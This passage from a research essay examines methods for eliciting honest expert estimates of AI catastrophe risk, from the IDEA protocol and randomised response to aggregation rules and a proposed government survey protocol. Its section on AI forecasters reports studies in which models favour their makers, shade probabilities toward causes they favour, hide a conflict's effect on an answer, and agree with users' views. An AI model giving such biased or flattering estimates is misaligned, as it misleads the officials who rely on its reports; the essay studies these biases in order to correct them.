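The simplest remedy is to collect everyone's estimate before anyone hears from the others. Delphi studies do this over several anonymous rounds. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a group discussion, as Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Each expert first studies the question alone and gives a private estimate. A facilitator shows the group how the estimates compare, and the experts discuss the evidence and what the question means. They then give a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, so a high estimate can't drop out just because the group failed to settle on a single figure.

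When asked for a probability, experts give the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, then their best guess. Starting with the extremes makes them consider the evidence for each before they settle on a number. Asking for a range probably also helps experts who would feel foolish giving 20% as a best guess but comfortable giving it as an upper limit. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background data until after the first round, because people anchor on it. If a questionnaire on AI opened with the 5% median from an earlier survey, many experts would probably answer 5%.

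Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the procedure on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef that later data would settle, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. Of the 76 participants, 58 finished both rounds. Of those, 44 changed at least one best estimate after the discussion, and 36 of the 44 became more accurate. Participants also gave ranges meant to contain the truth 80% of the time. The groups' combined ranges did so 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after it. Neither experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, so an organiser who invites only the most eminent people may narrow the range of views without improving the estimates.

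In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used IDEA to ask cybersecurity experts how likely criminals were to succeed in creating malware with an AI system's help, given the hardest hacking task the system could solve. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it. They put the chance of success at 30–35% with the AI systems of the time, and at 40–65% with a system that could solve the hardest tasks. The organisers put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups, which should make it easier to disagree with an employer's view. But they also told everyone that the chance without AI was 25%, which may have lowered the estimates.

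The cyberattack model had six components, including malware creation, the number of attackers, and the damage from each attack. Breaking a catastrophe into components lets experts answer questions they know something about, but it also compounds any bias in their answers. If experts lowered each of the six estimates by a fifth to sound reasonable, the product would fall by about three-quarters (1 − 0.8⁶), although no single answer would look dishonest.

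The main weakness of IDEA for AI catastrophe is that nobody can check the answers. In the reef study, the researchers could see that people who changed their minds had usually learned something. When experts on extinction move closer together after a discussion, they may have learned something or given in to the group. An organiser could investigate this by showing some groups only their members' arguments and other groups their members' estimates as well. If estimates converged much more in the groups that saw them, conformity would be the more likely explanation.

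IDEA also can't capture the views of people who don't take part. Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, 11 accepted, and seven answered every question. The work is demanding, too. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts used IDEA, and each had to give 50 best guesses, with ranges and written reasons, for a single model of ransomware attacks. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that few people understand both AI development and the field where the harm would occur.

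In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models replace people as all the panellists and the mediator. Models face no career penalty for giving a pessimistic estimate, and researchers can rerun the panel with one detail changed. But the models were trained on text that people chose to publish, so their estimates could reproduce the filter that the researchers wanted to avoid.

### Randomised response

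Anonymity protects experts only if they trust whoever collects their answers. Randomised response, which Warner proposed in 1965, gives some protection even if an employer reads every answer. Suppose a survey asks AI researchers whether they put the chance of a defined catastrophe at 10% or more. Each uses a private random device, such as a spinner on their phone. With probability *p* they answer truthfully, and otherwise they flip a coin to choose yes or no. Nobody else knows which they did, so any single "yes" may have come from the coin.

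The researchers running the survey can still work out the true share of worried experts:

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{observed share}-(1-p)/2}{p}$$

Suppose *p* is 0.7 and 36% of experts say yes. Out of 100 experts, about 30 let the coin decide their answer, and 15 of those say yes. The other 21 yeses come from the 70 who answer truthfully, so the true share is 30%.

The coin makes the result less precise. For 100 people, the standard error (how far chance typically moves the result) is about 6.9 percentage points, compared with 4.6 for direct questions. Matching the precision of 100 direct answers would take about 224 people. The coin also protects respondents only partly. In this example, an employer who sees a "yes" can raise their estimate of the probability that the expert is worried from 30% to 71%. Lowering *p* to 0.3 would reduce that to 44%, but it would increase the standard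 error to 16.5 points. The method therefore suits a survey of a whole company or field better than one of a twenty-person safety team.

Tests of randomised response have had mixed results. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments showing that it could produce lower and less accurate estimates than direct questions. People with nothing to admit feared that an innocent "yes" would look like an admission. Some estimates were negative. In a survey of experts with *p* at 0.7, for example, 15% should say yes even if nobody is worried, so if only 10% do, the formula puts the share of worried experts at −7%.

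A small change to the design reduced the problem, which disappeared when the behaviour was socially desirable or the researchers just described it that way. The method may therefore work well for AI risk where worry is already respectable, but fail in a company where a worried employee most needs protection. Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, found surprisingly few applications of the method in the half century after Warner proposed it.

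### Paying for accuracy

Payment can give experts a reason to be candid even when candour is unpopular. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect their best score if they report what they really believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an expert believes the probability is *q* but reports *f*, the expected penalty is

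$$q(1-f)^2+(1-q)f^2=q(1-q)+(f-q)^2$$

The expert can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when *f* equals *q*, so honesty pays.

Paying experts for accuracy may give them only a small financial incentive to be candid. Suppose an organiser pays $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier penalty. An expert who believes the risk is 10% and reports that figure can expect $910. Reporting 2% instead lowers the expected payment to $903.60. An expert who values the goodwill lost by reporting 10% at more than $6.40 therefore does better to report 2%.

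Scoring makes people try harder. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, a few weeks ahead. Some could win $100 for the best Brier scores, while others knew a lottery would decide who won. The first group was clearly more accurate. None of these people had a job at stake, so the experiment doesn't show that a prize can overcome fear of an employer.

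A scoring rule that encourages honest weather forecasts would push forecasts of extinction risk downward. The organiser can pay only if humanity survives, and the payment is then $1,000 × (1 − *f* ²), where *f* is the forecast probability of extinction. This is highest when *f* is zero, so an expert who cared about the money would report no risk, whatever they believed.

Distant payout dates weaken the incentive to be honest, even for catastrophes that leave people alive to collect. At 5% interest, the $6.40 that a forecaster gains in 2100 by being honest is worth about 17 cents today. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, because feedback comes too slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

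To find better substitutes for the question of whether AI will cause extinction by 2100, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked 21 experts and three skilled forecasters which events would change their minds about it. They turned the answers into 75 questions that could eventually be settled. One was whether AI systems would, by 2030, do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Eight forecasters judged how much the answer to each question would shift their estimate of the chance of extinction. On average, the new questions due to resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

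Even so, the best of the new questions scored only about 6% of the maximum on the researchers' measure of how informative an answer would be. An expert could also forecast the asset freeze honestly but understate how much it would raise the risk of extinction, because no scoring rule can check that last step of the reasoning.

### Predicting what others will say

When nobody can check the outcome, organisers can pay experts according to other people's answers. The economist Dražen Prelec proposed one such method in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Everyone answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. A person who gives answer *k* receives

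$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}+\alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

Here *x̄* is the share of people who gave an answer, *y* is the person's own prediction of that share, and *ȳ* is the geometric average of everyone's predictions. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second term rewards accurate predictions, and the positive number *α* sets its weight.

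The method rewards honesty because people treat their own view as evidence of what others think. A worried expert will usually expect worry to be more common than a calm expert does, and so should expect "yes, I'm worried" to be more common than the group predicts. Suppose everyone predicts that 20% will say yes, and 30% do. Each "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and each "no" loses 0.13. Because it rewards people for revealing a view that others underestimate, the method suits cases of pluralistic ignorance. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frank and others in which it improved honesty in online surveys.

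But Prelec proved only that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that it is the best strategy if other people are honest too. Suppose 30% of experts are worried but half of them hide it, and the group again predicts that 20% will say yes. Only 15% do, so each "yes" scores −0.29 and each "no" scores +0.06. The first experts to speak up would be penalized, as they might be in a company meeting.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy used the same two questions differently in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Their method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted. Suppose 60% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 90% to say the same. The other 40% know that it isn't, but expect 80% to say it is. On average, the group predicts that 86% will say yes. Only 60% do, so the method picks no, the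 correct answer, even though the majority said yes.

This method could help when a few insiders know something that most experts don't, such as how an unreleased AI system behaves. However, it needs a random sample, because a skewed one can also make an answer surprisingly popular. Skewed sampling made the survey on digital minds hard to interpret, too.

In reciprocal scoring, a method from Karger and colleagues, organisers divide forecasters into two groups and pay each person for coming close to the other group's median. They don't ask experts for their own views. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the best strategy is to look for it too.

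In the experiment with 1,284 people, a third group could win $100 by matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. On the main measure, this group was as accurate as the group rewarded by Brier score and more accurate than the group with no incentive. It did slightly worse than the Brier group on a second measure, which used participants' whole range of forecasts. The organisers had paid the superforecasters for accuracy on questions with known answers, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. A panel forecasting extinction would lack that reason, because nobody can score its forecasts.

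In an August 2020 study, two teams of skilled forecasters predicted how each of 13 policies would change the number of deaths from COVID-19 in the United States. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order. They also agreed on forecasts that were far too low, so two groups can evidently agree because they share a mistake. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual toll was about 379,000 in 2020 and had already reached 317,000 for 2021 by late September. In a later survey, seven of the 19 forecasters who responded admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though by only about 15% on average.

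If the reference group is filtered, reciprocal scoring copies the filter. In the first worked example, the median of all 100 experts was 10%, but the median of the 56 who spoke when high estimates were costly was only 2%. Suppose an organiser uses those 56 as the reference group. A forecaster who believes 10% and knows how the group will answer maximises the prize by reporting 2%. Karger and colleagues allow for people who also care about the truth. In their model, the best report is a weighted average:

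$$f=\frac{\alpha\times\text{own belief}+\pi\times\text{expected answer of the others}}{\alpha+\pi}$$

In this formula, *α* is how much the forecaster cares about being right and *π* is the size of the prize. The forecaster reports 6% if the two are equal and 4% if *π* is three times *α*, so a larger prize makes the distortion worse. A reference group of committed campaigners would pull reports up in the same way.

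Karger and colleagues recommend choosing forecasters with strong records, so that nobody has reason to expect a biased answer, but a good record on short-term questions may not carry over to questions about extinction. They also concede that a forecaster gains by ignoring information the other group doesn't have. To address this, they propose using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the team will almost certainly find it. But outsiders may have no chance of finding a confidential test result inside an AI company.

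### Prediction markets inside companies

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the price implies a 30% chance of the event. An employee can bet that a project will fail without telling the manager in person, and anyone who thinks the price is too optimistic can profit by correcting it.

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and a third company, and found that they improved on the forecasts of the companies' own experts. According to a 2013 draft of the paper, Ford's market on weekly car sales had a mean squared error 25% lower than that of Ford's official forecaster. If the two were equally accurate, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so this evidence is only suggestive.

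Google's markets were too optimistic, above all about whether projects would finish on time. The draft's estimates imply that when the market gave a project a 50% chance of meeting its deadline, the true chance was nearer 25%. Members of the project team and their friends made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet on success, perhaps to impress management or because they believed in their work. The optimism also rose after good days for Google's share price, which suggests it came more from mood than from calculation. More experienced traders bet against it, and it had largely disappeared by the end of the two and a half years of data. The draft also reports optimism in Ford's markets for predicting which new car features would appeal to focus groups, but the published abstract mentions optimism only at Google.

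These markets can protect individuals who forecast bad news, but managers can still close the market itself. Cowgill and Zitzewitz knew of four companies where senior management closed or limited a market after it had forecast problems with projects. At Google, by contrast, when traders correctly expected the company to keep failing to hire a senior executive, another executive joked to the staff that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company" and changed the search. The company met its hiring target that quarter.

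An AI company could run markets on whether a new system will pass a particular safety test, or whether a serious incident will happen within a year. It couldn't usefully run one on extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so the contract would be worthless however likely people thought extinction was. Google avoided markets on its advertising revenue, partly because the prices would have been inside information. A company selling shares to the public would have the same worry about a market on whether its next AI system is dangerous.

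The size of the rewards also matters. Google spent $10,000 a quarter on prizes, about $25–100 per active trader. That was enough to interest people in taking part, but it is far less than the equity an AI researcher might expect to gain from a successful release.

### What anonymity costs

Most of these methods hide who said what, so experts may put less thought into numbers they will never have to defend. In Karger and colleagues' experiment, the unscored group was less accurate, although the experiment tested rewards for accuracy, not anonymity. Organisers can keep some accountability by using code names, as Hemming and colleagues did in their reef study. An outside body could hold the list of names, score each person's short-term forecasts and return the results privately.

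Anonymity also makes it easier to exaggerate. A campaigner who believes the risk is 10% could write 90% on an anonymous form without risking ridicule. In a panel of ten, that exaggeration would raise the mean by eight percentage points. Asking for written reasons makes this harder, because other panellists can then challenge an estimate without knowing whose it is.

Anonymity can fail in small groups. Murray and colleagues published their experts' individual estimates without names, but listed the experts in the acknowledgements. Someone who knew most of the group might guess who gave the highest figure. Publishing only an average doesn't fully solve this. If seven people take part and six compare their answers, those six can work out the seventh person's answer by multiplying the average by seven and subtracting their own figures. The risk is greatest for the questions where insiders matter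 most, because only a handful of people may know how a particular AI system behaves.

Larger studies can credit participants without exposing their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* names many of its panellists as co-authors but reports their ratings only in aggregate, and others could stay anonymous. This helps keep individual answers private in a panel of 272, although a colleague can still ask a named participant what they said.

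### Matching the method to the distortion

The table ranks the methods by how well each is likely to deal with a particular cause of distortion. The ranking is a judgement, because no experiment has compared all the methods on AI risk.

| Cause of distortion | Best option | Second choice | Likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment for a high estimate | Anonymous estimates held by an outside body | Randomised response, in large groups that trust it | Small prizes for accuracy |
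| Following earlier speakers | Private estimates before discussion | Randomised response | Markets, where everyone sees the current price |
| Wrong beliefs about colleagues' views | Asking for predictions of others' answers | Anonymous feedback between rounds | Reciprocal scoring |
| Carelessness or exaggeration, on questions settled soon | Proper scoring rules | Prediction markets | Anonymity without scoring |
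| Carelessness or exaggeration, on extinction | Written reasons that others can challenge | Scored questions about early warning signs | Scoring or betting on extinction itself |
| Invitations and refusals that depend on experts' views | None of these methods | | All of them |

For extinction and other distant catastrophes, the best of these designs is to collect private estimates before discussion. This doesn't require a known outcome or hundreds of participants, and it addresses the conformity seen in the smoke-filled room experiment. Asking each expert to predict the group's answer adds only one question, and is more useful for detecting hidden disagreement than for setting payments. Reciprocal scoring is the least suitable design here because it rewards experts for repeating whatever bias they expect in others.

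Scoring rules and markets become more useful when a decision concerns an AI system due next month, because the outcomes are known while people still remember their forecasts. Before each release, a company could ask a random sample of its staff for private estimates, have an outside body keep the names, and score the estimates that can soon be checked. Employees who distrusted the arrangement could still refuse to answer, so the outside body would also need to record how many did.

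## Designs for combining and delivering estimates

Whoever turns experts' estimates into what the decision-maker sees can add a new filter, even if every expert has answered honestly. In the first worked example, 40 experts believed the risk was 2%, 40 believed it was 10% and 20 believed it was 30%, so their mean estimate was 10.8%. When voicing a high estimate carried a social penalty, only 56 of the 100 experts spoke, and their stated estimates averaged 6.9%.

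### Correcting for silence

One correction treats each expert who spoke as standing for several like them who didn't. An expert with a 20% chance of speaking stands for five people, so the four who said 30% count as 20. The twenty who said 10% had an even chance of speaking and count as 40, and the 32 who said 2% also count as 40. If *x* is an expert's estimate and *s* is their chance of speaking, the corrected mean is

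$$\frac{\sum x/s}{\sum 1/s}=\frac{40\times 2\%+40\times 10\%+20\times 30\%}{100}=10.8\%$$

The correction depends on accurate estimates of each expert's chance of speaking. If the organisers thought that the most worried experts had a 40% chance of speaking, the four who spoke would count as only ten, and the mean would come out at 8.7%. Even with the right chances, the corrected mean varies with how many of the most worried experts happen to speak. On average four of the twenty do, but about 40% of the time the number will be two or fewer, or six or more. The corrected mean is 8.7% if two speak and 12.5% if six do.

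The organisers can't tell from the replies alone how likely each group was to speak. In 1946 the American statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed sending everyone a cheap questionnaire, then drawing a random sample of the people who hadn't replied and putting much more effort into reaching them. In the example, the organisers might pick 11 of the 44 silent experts and persuade all of them to answer. On average, two would say 2%, five would say 10% and four would say 30%. Each stands for four silent experts, so the organisers would estimate that about 8, 20 and 16 of the silent experts hold those views. Adding the experts who had already spoken gives totals of 40, 40 and 20, from which the organisers can calculate the mean for all the experts and each group's chance of speaking.

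This works well only if nearly everyone in the second sample answers. In the poll behind *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, personal emails brought only three more replies after two reminders had failed. Phoning people and paying them to answer a single question might have worked better than asking them again to fill in the form.

Following up also requires knowing who hasn't replied. In that poll, most people got a unique link, which showed the organisers who had answered. The organisers could reach members of the Greek AI association only through a mailing list, so they couldn't tell which of those members had replied. Employees of AI companies may distrust a personal link, so an outside body should keep the list of who has replied separate from the answers.

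### Bounds when follow-up fails

Without a follow-up, the organisers can still show how far off the mean might be. If they assume only that the 44 silent experts hold estimates between 0% and 30%, the mean for all 100 lies between 3.8% and 17.0%. The economist Charles Manski has long argued for publishing bounds like these instead of a single figure that depends on an untested assumption. A minister could see from them that the 6.9% might be much too low or somewhat too high.

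The bounds are very wide when few people answer. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 15% of the researchers took part, and the mean probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 16.2%. If the other 85% could give any probability from 0% to 100%, the mean for the whole group could be from 2.4% to 87.4%.

Bounds on the median are more robust when more than half the experts reply. In the worked example, the median must lie between 2% and 10% whatever the silent experts believe. Following up with a sample of the silent experts also helps, even if some refuse. If eight of the 11 sampled answer, the three who refuse represent 12 silent experts, compared with 44 without the follow-up. The gap between the bounds on the mean then shrinks from 13.2 percentage points to 3.6, ignoring sampling error.

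### How averaging can act as a filter

Organisers also have to choose a rule for combining the estimates. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest estimates, here 20% at each end, and averages the rest. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability into odds (10% is odds of 1 to 9), multiplies the odds of all *n* experts, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability.

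| Rule | All 100 experts | Heard, high estimates costly | Heard, high estimates rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.8% | 6.9% | 15.8% |
| Median | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Trimmed mean | 7.3% | 5.1% | 15.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.9% | 4.4% | 11.8% |

Even if all 100 experts give estimates, the rule for combining them can lower the result as much as the silence of 44 experts did. The geometric mean of all 100 experts' odds gives 6.9%, the same as the ordinary mean without those 44. Trimming lowers the mean from 10.8% to 7.3% because it removes all twenty of the most worried experts but only half of the least worried. An organiser could adopt trimming as routine protection against outliers and unintentionally lower the result, because when most estimates are close to zero, only the high ones can be far from the rest.

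Trimming limits the damage from people who misread the question or type 90 when they mean 9. *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (2020) cites work on an economic survey in which trimming the outer forecasts reduced the influence of underconfident forecasters, while trimming the inner ones reduced that of overconfident ones. But an organiser needs past results showing whether forecasters are underconfident or overconfident to choose between these methods, and nobody has such results for AI catastrophe.

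The geometric mean has a good record on ordinary questions. Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that it beat both the mean and the median on 69 questions about world politics. *ForecastBench* (2024) tested ways of combining AI systems' forecasts and found hardly any difference between them. The median and the trimmed mean each had a Brier score of 0.197, and the geometric mean of odds scored 0.194, a difference well within the margin of error.

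The rules differ much more when someone gives an extreme answer. If nine experts say 10% and a tenth says 0.001%, the mean falls only to 9.0%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 4.2%. If the tenth says exactly zero, the geometric mean falls to zero. Someone who wants to play down a risk can therefore pull the geometric mean down by giving an extremely low estimate, and on a question like extinction nobody can show that the estimate is unreasonable.

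Trimming offers less protection against deliberate exaggeration than people expect. In *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) studied groups in which each person wants the result to be as close as possible to their own preferred figure. They proved that under any trimmed mean except the median, almost everyone ends up reporting one extreme or the other. The table applies their result to five panellists whose honest estimates are 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%.

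| Rule | All five are honest | All five try to move the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.6% | 20% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 5.7% | 10% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |

Under the ordinary mean, four panellists say 0% to pull the result down and the fifth says 100%, so the result is 20%. The most worried panellist gains the most because an estimate can be raised much further above 30% than it can be lowered below 10%. Under the median, nobody gains by lying. In Louis and colleagues' laboratory experiment, groups of five misreported about as much with light trimming as without it, and reported more honestly when the median decided the outcome.

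Banks had a similar incentive when they set Libor, an interest rate on which many loans depended. Each bank on the panel reported its own borrowing costs, and the organisers averaged the middle half of the reports. *The Manipulation Potential of Libor and Euribor* (Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam, 2017) found that other ways of calculating the rate could have made manipulation much less effective. An earlier version, *Are interest rate fixings fixed?*, recommended using a large panel and replacing the trimmed mean with the median.

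But the median can hide a worried minority. If the twenty experts who believe 30% came to believe 90%, the median would stay at 10% while the mean rose to 22.8%. A minister who thinks each expert equally likely to be right should use the mean, because the mean is then the minister's own probability of the harm. A minister who suspects exaggeration should look at the median. Publishing both, along with the whole distribution, makes it harder for an organiser to pick the convenient one. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2026 survey on catastrophe gives mostly medians, so its 10% for a world of rapid AI progress could come from a panel that broadly agrees or from one in which a third of the experts are very worried.

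### Lists, dates and who commissions the work

An organiser who can add experts after the first replies come in can change the combined estimate without changing any individual one. Publishing the rule for choosing experts before sending invitations prevents this, as long as the rule itself doesn't favour one side. For example, a rule that selects people who have published on AI catastrophe would include few who think the subject is a waste of time.

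Officials can also suppress an estimate by delaying it until after a vote. Statistical agencies avoid this by announcing publication dates long in advance, and in 2017 Britain's Office for National Statistics also stopped showing ministers its figures before everyone else. But a fixed date doesn't protect the people who produce the figures. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published weak job figures on schedule, and President Trump dismissed its commissioner the same day, alleging without evidence that someone had rigged them.

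Economic forecasting offers some evidence that the audience for a forecast shouldn't also control it. The economist Jeffrey Frankel reported in 2011 that official budget forecasts in 33 countries were too optimistic on average, and that the bias was larger three years ahead than one year ahead. Chile had largely avoided the problem. Its budget depends on estimates of the economy's trend growth and the long-run price of copper, and independent panels make both, so the finance minister can't choose convenient ones. Chile differs from other countries in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

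### Getting past the managers

Aviation has long collected bad news from people who could lose their jobs over it. In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines flight hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing there after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached other airlines.

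The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA generally won't fine or suspend someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, although this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The scheme has since received around two million reports.

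Denmark changed its rules more abruptly. In 2001 its parliament made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment for what they reported. Reports rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the first year under the new law. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection can't account for the whole rise. But a rise that large suggests that the old rules had kept a lot of information from the people responsible for safety.

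These reporting schemes collect accounts of past events, which are easier to check than a researcher's 10% estimate for a future system. They are therefore better evidence for protecting people who report worrying test results at AI companies than for protecting people who give a p(doom). NASA also warns that its reports can't show how common a problem is, because people choose what to report.

Since 1971, the US State Department's Dissent Channel has let staff send objections to policy to the department's leaders without going through their own superiors. In July 2021, about two dozen people at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and the government fell the following month. Like the warnings before the Challenger disaster, this warning is famous because it came true. The channel doesn't remove the social penalty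 for delivering bad news. When about 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent against a travel ban in 2017, the White House press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go".

### Real and appointed dissenters

A board that hears no objections could appoint a devil's advocate to argue that a new AI system is dangerous. No employee would then have to face the social penalty for raising the alarm. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an appointed dissenter affects a group in the same way as someone who really disagrees.

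Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award someone. Each participant favoured a low award and learned that two others agreed. In some groups a third person argued for a high award, either as their own opinion or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate. The researchers wrote the same arguments in advance for both cases. When participants listed their thoughts afterwards, those who had faced a devil's advocate mainly listed thoughts that supported what they already believed.

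Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups didn't know what the first kind really thought, knew that the second believed what they were arguing, and knew that the third didn't. Groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of the three. Assigning someone to argue a position seems to weaken the argument's effect even when that person agrees with it.

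In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth says that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She adds that a single person who challenges a unanimous majority can free others to think for themselves, even if that person is wrong. If so, a mistaken estimate of 30% could still help a board, because it might prompt a colleague who believes 10% to speak. None of these experiments measured whether groups made more accurate forecasts.

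A board should therefore look for people who hold a high or low estimate before it assigns anyone to defend one. If they don't want to sign their names, an outside body could confirm that their minority statement reflects their real views, and pass questions and answers between them and the board. The summary should also include the statement so that it isn't lost, as much of the disagreement about Iraq's weapons was.

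### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have no careers to lose by delivering bad news, and they now forecast about as well as the best people on many ordinary questions. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The comparison relied on extrapolation because the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reported a direct contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out chance. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

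AI forecasts are also cheap. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. But AI systems are weaker or untested on the questions a board would most want answered. About a year before Alexander wrote, they did significantly worse at conditional forecasts, such as how likely a harm would be if a company released a system.

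It is harder still to estimate whether the release would cause the harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing this with a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see the result. Alexander also points out that human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and AI solved one.

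Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, disputes how much the test shows. Its *Not So Fast* argues that many of the supposedly difficult questions, such as whether July would be the warmest on record, are easy to answer from a database. The company's clients ask about emerging risks with little data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, but AI catastrophe is also an emerging risk with little data.

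Some evidence supports the worry that AI systems reproduce the filters on human experts. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined questions that came with a current prediction-market price. None of the 527 forecasters tested beat that price once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons, and 442 did worse. If the best strategy is to stay close to what people already think, an AI system asked about extinction will probably stay close to published estimates.

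The companies that train these systems have an interest in the answers. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI responded more favourably about their own maker's controversies than about other companies'. The effect for xAI was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean complete favouritism. The study found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google, and it can't show whether the other four companies intended the bias.

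The same bias can affect probabilities. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Anthropic's Claude models gave lower probabilities when the user named Anthropic than when the user named a competitor. OpenAI's models showed no bias on this question, and Google's were slightly biased against Google. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely said that the conflict had changed its answer.

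AI systems can also shade their estimates upwards. Betley and colleagues also asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that a high answer would send money to a good cause or, in other versions, a bad one. Most models' estimates shifted towards whichever answer helped the good cause. A model that treats AI regulation as a good cause might likewise raise the risk estimate it gives a regulator.

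Mrinank Sharma and his colleagues found in 2023 that five leading AI assistants tended to agree with views their users had expressed. An official who asks an assistant "Isn't this risk exaggerated?" may therefore get a low estimate because the question implied one, much as Prendergast's yes men report what they think their managers believe.

Some bias in AI models' answers is easy to prevent. When Betley and colleagues had AI agents grade answers labelled with the model that had supposedly written them, the agents favoured some labels. The bias disappeared when the instructions told the agents to load only the questions and answers. Organisers could remove company names and the official's opinion from a question, then put the names back in a second version to see whether the answer changes. They should use models from several companies and report the results separately from the experts'.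 A thousand runs of one model still reflect only that model, and adding weaker models can make the combined forecast less accurate. In Wilson's contest, a team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professionals by 12 points.

### A proposed protocol for governments

The following protocol is a new proposal that combines these measures with private estimates before discussion. No government has adopted it.

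1. **Commission the survey independently.** Give it to a body that reports to the legislature, such as a national audit office, with a budget fixed for five years. The ministry responsible for AI can suggest questions but can't veto them.
2. **Define the harms.** Publish each question before anyone answers it, with a threshold and a deadline, and repeat the main questions every year. Include some questions that will resolve within a year.
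3. **Fix the list.** Draw names at random from AI researchers, technical staff at AI companies, specialists in the relevant harms and forecasters with good records. Publish the selection rule and the size of each group before sending invitations.
4. **Collect private estimates.** Ask for reasons and for a guess at the group's median, hold an anonymous discussion, then ask again. Keep both rounds.
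5. **Follow up the silent.** Contact a random quarter of those who didn't reply, and offer them a fee and a much shorter form.
6. **Show everything.** Publish the full distribution, the median, the untrimmed mean and the bounds, with separate results for each group that is large enough to protect its members. Put any AI forecasts in their own column.
7. **Print the disagreement.** Let any three experts add a short statement, signed or unsigned, explaining why they think the risk is higher or lower than the median. Put these statements in the summary.
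8. **Publish on a date set by law.** Ministers, legislators and the public should receive the results at the same moment.
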